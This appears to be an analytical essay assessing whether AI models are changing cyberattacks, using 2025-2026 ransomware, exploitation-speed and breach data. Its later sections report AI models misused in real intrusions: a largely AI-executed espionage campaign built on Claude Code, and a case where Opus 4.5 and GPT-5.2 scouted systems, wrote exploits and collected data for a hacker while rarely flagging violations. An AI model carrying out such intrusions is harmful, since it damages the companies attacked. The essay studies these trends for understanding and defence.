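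Reports conflict on how the size of extortion victims is changing. Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025) puts the median victim in the third quarter of 2025 at 362 employees, up 27% from the previous quarter. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Ransomware Attacks up 20% Year-Over-Year* (2026), small and medium-sized businesses suffered most of the attacks between April and June 2026, but attacks on large enterprises rose 74%. The security company Black Kite found that the share of victims with revenue of $50 million to $100 million had risen to 29.3%. Gangs appear to be attacking more companies of every size, and the typical victim is a medium-sized company.

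Falling income gives ransomware gangs a reason to attack more victims, with or without AI. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65% in 2024, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. Verizon describes gangs trying to make up for thinner margins by attacking more victims. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports similar findings by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Gangs publicly named nearly 8,000 victims in 2025, 50% more than in 2024, while total payments fell.

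Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes Akira, a gang that attacks as many companies as it can regardless of their size. In July and August 2025 it used a single vulnerability to reach record numbers of victims. Its ransom demands are lower than other gangs', but more of its victims pay. Akira spread the fixed cost of exploiting that vulnerability over many victims, as Carlini's formula implies an attacker should, and the vulnerable product had enough users to make the effort worthwhile.

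Attacks on high-value targets were also profitable in 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average payment rose 176% in the second quarter to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. A few very large payments, many from prominent law firms, raised the average. The group that attacked those firms tricked employees instead of exploiting software flaws, then threatened to publish clients' legal records.

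Break-ins may be getting cheaper. Poddar reports that criminals paid an average of $1,427 for access to a victim's network in 2023 and $439 in 2026. This drop could make smaller firms worth attacking. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 10.7% of attacks that get in succeed, and that 30% of those victims pay. At those rates, access to a firm that would pay a $40,000 ransom is worth about $1,280 to a buyer before other costs, which is less than the 2023 price but almost three times the 2026 price. AI may not have caused the drop, since a glut of stolen passwords would also lower the price, as would gangs offering less because fewer victims pay.

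Counts of victims are also less reliable than they look, because most come from the websites where gangs name the companies they have attacked. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 names in the first three months of the year, the second-highest first quarter on record, and describes the long growth as leveling off. Verizon warns that gangs repost old victims and invent new ones to look successful. It matched names against payments to known gang accounts and found that a typical gang had received money from only about 9% of its published victims.

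The least valuable systems hardly appear in ransomware figures, because criminals use them as tools for attacking others. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Dutch police removed malware from 14,971 WordPress sites that criminals had been using to infect visitors. Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated cellular modems whose control pages anyone on the internet could reach. Mining companies and utilities had installed many such devices at remote sites, and attackers route traffic through them to hide its origin. Attackers already take over neglected systems in bulk, and neither case required AI.

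### Faster attacks on known flaws

The prediction that attackers would move faster has the most data. According to Garrity, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers were using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On publication day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
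| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to 1 year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The second row covers flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. They started using almost as many of these in the first six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. An attacker with an AI model and a published fix could exploit flaws this quickly, so this figure fits the thesis better than any other for early 2026.

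It is still weak evidence. The first row fell, so the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication or earlier barely changed. Garrity's figure is about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Since the number of published flaws grew much faster, the chance that attackers use a given new flaw within a month has fallen. The share that attackers used by publication day also shows no clear trend. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024 and 29% for 2025, and the share then fell back to 23%.

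The median age of exploited flaws can also fall without attackers working faster. Suppose attackers use one flaw in every 100, whatever its age. With 10,000 new flaws and 10,000 old ones, they use 100 of each. If the number of new flaws rises to 14,500, they use 145 new ones and 100 old ones, so the median age falls.

VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* (2026) cites a more alarming figure from Google's M-Trends report. The mean time to exploit a flaw has dropped to minus seven days, so attackers often start before a fix exists. This doesn't contradict Garrity, because a few zero-days that went unnoticed for months can pull the mean below zero while the median stays well above it. If attackers used one flaw 181 days before its fix and two others 80 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days and the median 80.

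Attackers can also get faster in other ways. Charrier and colleagues saw the gap between publication and widespread use shrinking among Chinese espionage groups before 2026, and they attribute this to groups sharing exploits they used to guard.

How much attackers gain from speed depends on how fast their victims patch. Verizon used more than a billion scanning records to follow the flaws in CISA's catalog. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week. After four weeks, 35% were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. An attacker who can build an exploit in a day can therefore reach nearly all of the original targets, almost three times as many as one who needs four weeks. But this applies to organizations that scan for flaws and fix them. An abandoned router stays vulnerable for years, so its owner gains nothing when attackers are slow.

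### More varied attacks

Evidence about variety comes from AI companies, which can see what attackers ask their models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' known methods. The median account used AI for 16 methods in each half of that year, so variety did not grow by this measure.

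The methods were also familiar. Verizon analyzed 793 of these accounts with Anthropic and found that 55 known hacking programs could already carry out the median method. Less than 2.5% of observations involved a method with one such program or none. Verizon concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to do common things faster.

The stage at which attackers used AI did change. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, partly because more attackers asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Much of the effort of attacking each target goes into that stage, so the change matters more for small firms than the number of methods does. But it started from a low base, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move from one machine to another within a victim's network, while 560 used it to write malware. Guru and colleagues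 acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

These counts are also a poor test of the prediction, because they measure how many kinds of help an attacker asked for. In Lohn's model, whether a million attempts can get through layered defenses depends on how much one attempt differs from the next. Nobody has published a measurement of that for a real campaign.

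AI can help attackers write better phishing messages, but this apparently hasn't gotten them into more organizations. Phishing made up 44% of the ways into a network that attackers asked Anthropic's models to help with. In Verizon's records, it started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon notes that its records would miss any increase in fraud against individuals.

### Whom attackers chose when AI helped

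Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that security analyses by AI companies provide growing evidence of AI use in real attacks. Unlike attack totals, individual cases can show whether attackers used AI on targets they would once have ignored.

Guru and colleagues write that the attackers in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Verizon calls the campaign state-sponsored and largely AI-executed. People built a system around Anthropic's Claude Code that gave it ordinary security-testing tools, and the model then ran the commands, chose the next step and decided which data to collect. The attackers used 30 methods, no more than some accounts that Anthropic rated low risk, so the campaign was new in how much of the work ran without a person.

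These are targets that spies have always considered worth a skilled person's time. The campaign shows that AI can replace some of that time, but not that attackers used the time saved to go after lesser targets. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose product did the work, and Manheim thought the company had exaggerated how autonomous the attack was.

A case from June 2026 fits the thesis more closely. Uren describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and gave the models vague instructions. The models looked up which of a company's systems were exposed, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it worked and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same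 with a free model on his own computer.

In this case AI clearly removed the need for expertise, and nothing in the account suggests that the victims were unusually valuable. But the hacker used more than 1,000 sessions to break into 14 companies, an average of more than 70 each, so he still spent a lot of his own time. Uren reports stolen data but no earnings, which fits the argument that the work after a break-in is the harder part. Investigators learned the hacker's full name because he edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from. The case is public only because he was careless, and a more careful person using the same models might never appear in any record.

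Attackers can also reach large numbers of victims with little or no AI. Uren's newsletter covers FortiBleed, a campaign that began in February 2026, when attackers scanned the internet for one maker's security devices and guessed their passwords. They initially chose victims who used this equipment and had weak passwords, and later expanded to other targets. Uren does not attribute the campaign's success to AI.

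Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. By mid-2026 Garrity had linked 126 published flaws to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and knew of attacks on only one of them. But Glasswing had begun only in April, and half of the newly exploited flaws in his catalog had been public for 80 days or more before anyone saw an attack.

Some attackers choose a company because it gives them access to others. Uren's newsletter reports that in June 2026 hackers used an old login to get into Klue, a business intelligence platform. They stole the digital keys linking customers' Klue accounts to other services and used them to raid the Salesforce accounts of at least five security firms. The newsletter mentions no use of AI.

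Other companies' products or services played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% a year earlier. A neglected product can therefore become a target because one important customer uses it.

### When the record could answer the question

The next editions of these sources will be better tests of AI's effect on attacks. Verizon's data run from November to October each year, so the edition due in 2027 will be the first to cover breaches from when capable models were on sale. Google's count for 2026 should show whether criminals have begun to use more zero-days.

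Verizon also reports a pattern that could test the attention constraint more directly than any of the four predictions. It followed about 1,000 exploited flaws for six years and asked how likely attackers were to return to a flaw they had stopped using. The probability halves after about 30 days without activity, halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as if nobody had ever exploited the flaw. Verizon explains this by saying that attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at once, and warns that AI could overturn this assumption.

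If AI agents did that upkeep, attackers would have little reason to drop an exploit that still worked on some machines, and the probability should fall much more slowly. This test is better in one way than counting exploited flaws, because a surge in newly published flaws would not by itself make attackers return to old ones. More sensors could still distort the test by detecting activity that used to go unseen.

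The next editions will still leave some things hidden. The record of an attack seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Catalogs also depend on somebody noticing an attack, and few people would set up a decoy to detect attacks on a booking program that 500 clinics use. If attackers began exploiting 200 obscure products in half a year and the catalogs caught one in ten, Garrity's count would rise by 20, or 4%, which is less than the 10% it rose in the first half of 2026.

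The EU's new requirement to report exploited flaws may fill part of this gap, because it also covers makers of products that no security company watches. But it will raise the number of known attacks on small products just as capable AI models spread, so the first increase will be hard to interpret.
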